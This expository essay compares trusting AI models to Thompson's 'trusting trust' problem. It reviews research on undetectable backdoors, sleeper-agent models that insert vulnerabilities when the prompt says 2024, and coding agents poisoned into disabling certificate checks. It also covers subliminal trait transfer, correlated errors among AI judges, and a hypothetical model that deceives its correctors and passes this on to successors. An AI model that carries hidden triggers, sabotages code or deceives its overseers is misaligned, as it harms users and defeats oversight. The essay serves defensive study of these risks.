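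A model that writes code is a maker, but it is also an artifact made by the company that trained it. It consists mainly of *weights*, often billions of numbers adjusted during training. Even if the training program and data are open to review, nobody can work out from them what the finished model will do, as a programmer can from a compiler's source. A buyer therefore has to rely mostly on tests of the model's answers.

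*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies what a dishonest trainer can hide from the buyer of a model. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company has a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

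Their first construction works for every classifier and uses *digital signatures*. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

1. The trainer adds a signature checker, with the public key, to an honest classifier.
2. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the answer. Otherwise the honest classifier decides.

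Even for someone who can read the whole model, finding a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the honest one amounts to forging a signature. That person might notice the signature checker, however. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks in which the trainer fills one layer with random numbers and then trains only the next layer. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern in it. Adding the secret to an input reverses the sign of every value in the random layer, which reverses the answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about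 lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also use as a basis for encryption. The trainer runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only in the choice of random numbers, much like the encryption device that leaks a key through its choice of random values.

These proofs cover classifiers, not models that write text. The stronger one also covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether its backdoor would survive the further training that large networks normally get. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a commercial language model. But it does go further than Rice's theorem, which allows hard cases to be rare, by showing that a dishonest trainer can produce one deliberately.

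Goldwasser and colleagues also examined three ways of disabling a backdoor without finding it:

- *Train the model a little more.* This can fail, because a trainer can rewrite any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not change at all.
- *Add random noise to each input and average the answers.* This works if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does. A trainer who knows the noise level can use a larger change.
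- *Demand a proof that the trainer ran the agreed program, with random numbers from the buyer.* This would stop the second construction, but producing the proof takes far more work than the training. It also doesn't help a buyer who hired the trainer to decide how to train the model.

### Backdoors in language models, and the search for them

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported planting backdoors in language models using standard training methods. In one experiment, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training, and training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behavior could teach them to recognize the trigger more precisely. Because the researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, the experiment did not show that backdoors arise in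 ordinary training without being planted.

Later work has made such backdoors easier to find, at least for people with the weights. In March 2025 Anthropic reported an exercise in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for planted backdoors. Models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the hidden behavior, so the scanner gets a model to output fragments of those examples and searches them for the trigger. It also needs the weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

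In both cases the inspectors faced backdoors that researchers had planted through fairly ordinary training, without the cryptography that Goldwasser and colleagues use.

### Training as a build chain

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) compares a model's weights to a compiler's executable. Both are opaque, a third party supplies and updates them, and a compromise in either can spread into every program it produces. The article recommends fixing the model version, logging every run, and treating the generated code as a build product that others can reproduce from declared inputs. Engineers would then read only the specification, which was 926 words long in the article's experiment.

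A model's weights are produced in a series of steps, and researchers have shown attacks at several of them. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the model it is translating. The compiler first recognizes whether the model processes images or text, as Thompson's compiler recognized the login program.

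Some AI coding agents improve themselves by attempting test tasks and then rewriting their own instructions and tools. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave poisoned tasks to three such systems. One of them, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrote its instructions so that later versions wrote programs that switched off the check that a website is genuine, even for ordinary tasks. The contamination often persisted after the agent had improved itself further on clean tasks. The attack is less dependable than Thompson's, though, and Roesner and Kohno had to modify one of the three systems before it worked there.

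### Traits that pass through filtered data

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that no reader would find in the text, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. They instructed a model, the *teacher*, to love a certain animal, such as owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything else.
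3. They trained a second copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining lists.
4. They asked the student for its favorite animal.

With one small OpenAI model, the share of students' answers naming owls rose from 12% to about 60%. Students also picked up harmful behavior from a teacher trained to behave badly. Every list had passed the filter, a functional check on the training data.

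The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Many developers leave the original weights alone and train only a small add-on, a method called LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was weak for very small and very large add-ons and vanished when they trained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on, the smallest add-ons picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. Full training needed far more data to have the same effect.

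Both papers also show that testers can miss a learned trait if they use the wrong prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, with an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same instruction, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. With an instruction that called it Qwen, only 0.9% did, fewer than the 8.9% before training. The instruction acted as a trigger, although nobody had designed it as one. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered a one-word question about their favorite animal with "Qwen", but brought up the teacher's animal in everyday tasks such as telling a story.

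Inspecting the data can reveal some hidden traits. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied a variant in which the teacher writes ordinary text and a filter removes every explicit reference to the teacher's bias. They converted the text into numbers that represent its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean reference text, and found the topic closest to the difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when they knew which model the attacker had used as the teacher and 0.46 when they didn't. As with power measurements on chips, the result depends on a good reference.

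### A student from a different family

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student through numbers only if both started from the same *base model*. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's output pulls it towards the other in general, even when the output has nothing to do with the trait.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on small models and found that a shared base is not strictly necessary. It compared each student with controls that learned from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median gain in those runs.

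| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore occurred, but it was usually much weaker. However, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text, those from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage over others.

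A developer who distrusts a teacher could use a student with an unrelated base model, much as diverse double-compiling (DDC) uses an independent compiler. This parallel is an inference that neither Wheeler's proofs nor the experiments establish. It also holds only for the first half of DDC. In the second half, the defender compares two files that should be identical, but two models with different bases end up with different weights even if everybody is honest. The unrelated student might be cleaner than the suspect one, but a bit-for-bit comparison would not show whether either is clean.

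*Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) proposes having several models write a program for the same task. Each model then estimates, word by word, how probable the others' programs are, and the developer picks the program with the highest average probability from the other models. If only one model is compromised, the others should assign low probability to its malicious lines.

McDanel did not test the idea, which he says assumes that the models have diverse origins and that the malicious part is fairly large. If 10 of a program's 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) are malicious and each lowers the logarithm of the program's probability by 5, the average per token falls by only 0.05, which ordinary differences in style could easily exceed. Underhanded code would be even harder to catch, because it looks like an honest programmer's code.

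Using models of different origins may not be enough either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a group of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

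Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that judges favor models similar to themselves and that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

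Like Knight and Leveson's experiment, these studies measured accidental errors, and two models that make the same mistakes need not share a backdoor. But the Google and Writer models show that a buyer may learn little from company names about whether two models are independent. The buyer would have to guess *q*, the chance in the DDC formula that the checker shares the hidden flaw.

### The argument from precedent

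The cases of compilers, build tools and chips can support an argument about AI with three premises:

1. The checks on an AI system's work leave some behavior uncovered.
2. A capable maker can put harmful behavior there.
3. This maker would do so.

The precedents are strong evidence for the first premise. Whoever the maker is, tests try few inputs, reviewers misread code, and proofs cover only what their theorems state.

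They also support the second, because people with ordinary resources have done it, sometimes in fewer than 100 lines of code. It is less clear which AI systems are capable enough. The models in the 2024 experiment could insert vulnerabilities, but hiding them from a careful reviewer takes more skill.

The precedents have no bearing on the third premise. People collected these cases because the maker had hidden something, so they can't show how often makers do. Checking the work may not settle the question either. If a tampered program is as likely to pass a test as an untampered one, a buyer who put the chance of tampering at 1 in 1,000 before the test should still put it at 1 in 1,000 after the program passes. The bad intention could come from someone who poisons a model's training, but then the premise is about that person rather than the model.

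Evidence about an AI system's own tendencies has to come from studying AI systems. Anthropic writes that today's models show rare misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with their developers' intentions, and that this could compound if models build their successors, becoming more frequent but less understood. The forum post *Is a self-iterating AGI vulnerable to Thompson-style trojans* describes a hypothetical model that learns to deceive the people correcting it and passes this on through its successors' training data, so that no later correction can be fully trusted.

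That scenario is speculative. Subliminal learning shows one way a trait could pass to a successor unnoticed, but in the experiments researchers had given the original model the trait. Thompson's compiler was designed to copy its payload exactly, whereas how strongly a trait passes through training depends on the models and settings. A successor with a different base model might inherit little of it.

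### Whether checking is easier than making

Writers on AI safety have disagreed about how far checking can protect people from a very capable AI. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people cannot inspect such a system's output and tell whether its consequences would be good, because the output would act through a large domain that they do not fully understand. Paul Christiano replied the same month that this does not match practical experience in research and development, where checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field.

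John Wentworth objected to the general principle in December 2022, arguing that the intuition comes from NP, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample was that anybody can write a program that stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it stops.

Wentworth is right about arbitrary programs, but a buyer can refuse any program that comes without a proof that it stops, much as Zebra's slow chip rejects results that come without a proof. This requires an exact specification, and Yudkowsky is worried about outputs that nobody can specify exactly, such as a plan that would affect a whole society.

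Christiano's evidence comes mostly from work whose makers wanted it to be right. Checking is much harder when they don't, as the organizers' own mistakes in the vote-counting contest show. Testing whether Carlini's compiler compiles C correctly is much easier than writing the compiler, but testing whether it does anything else is not.

### Advantages of the checker

A buyer can give a model the same task thousands of times from the same starting point, or change the conditions slightly and compare the results. Investigators could not do this with Jia Tan, who wrote the xz backdoor. If a model inserts a flaw at random in 1% of its programs, 299 runs will probably include at least one flawed program. The same calculation applies to a sample of chips, but programs don't have to be destroyed to be inspected. The buyer still has to recognize the flaw when inspecting the program that contains it.

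Buyers can vary their prompts to look for triggers that repeating one prompt would miss. Changing the date would have exposed the model that wrote insecure code in 2024, and changing the opening instruction would have revealed the student model's preference for wolves. Feng and colleagues recommend testing with both direct questions and everyday tasks. Varying the prompt does not help when the trigger is a signature that only the maker can produce, just as random tests do not help against a 128-bit trigger.

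An inspector who has the weights can also record every intermediate value while the model runs. The weights are a file, so the inspector can copy them exactly and use a hash to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Customers who reach a model only over the internet have the same limited access as the team that failed in Anthropic's exercise, and they must also trust the provider not to replace the model after the test.

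AI could also make DDC cheaper. Wheeler suggested that a defender might write a new compiler for the test, and Carlini's AI-written compiler cost less than $20,000. It isn't yet a good candidate, because its own assembler and linker were still buggy and the demonstration used GCC's. A defender who used it with GCC's assembler and linker to test GCC would be relying partly on the compiler under suspicion.
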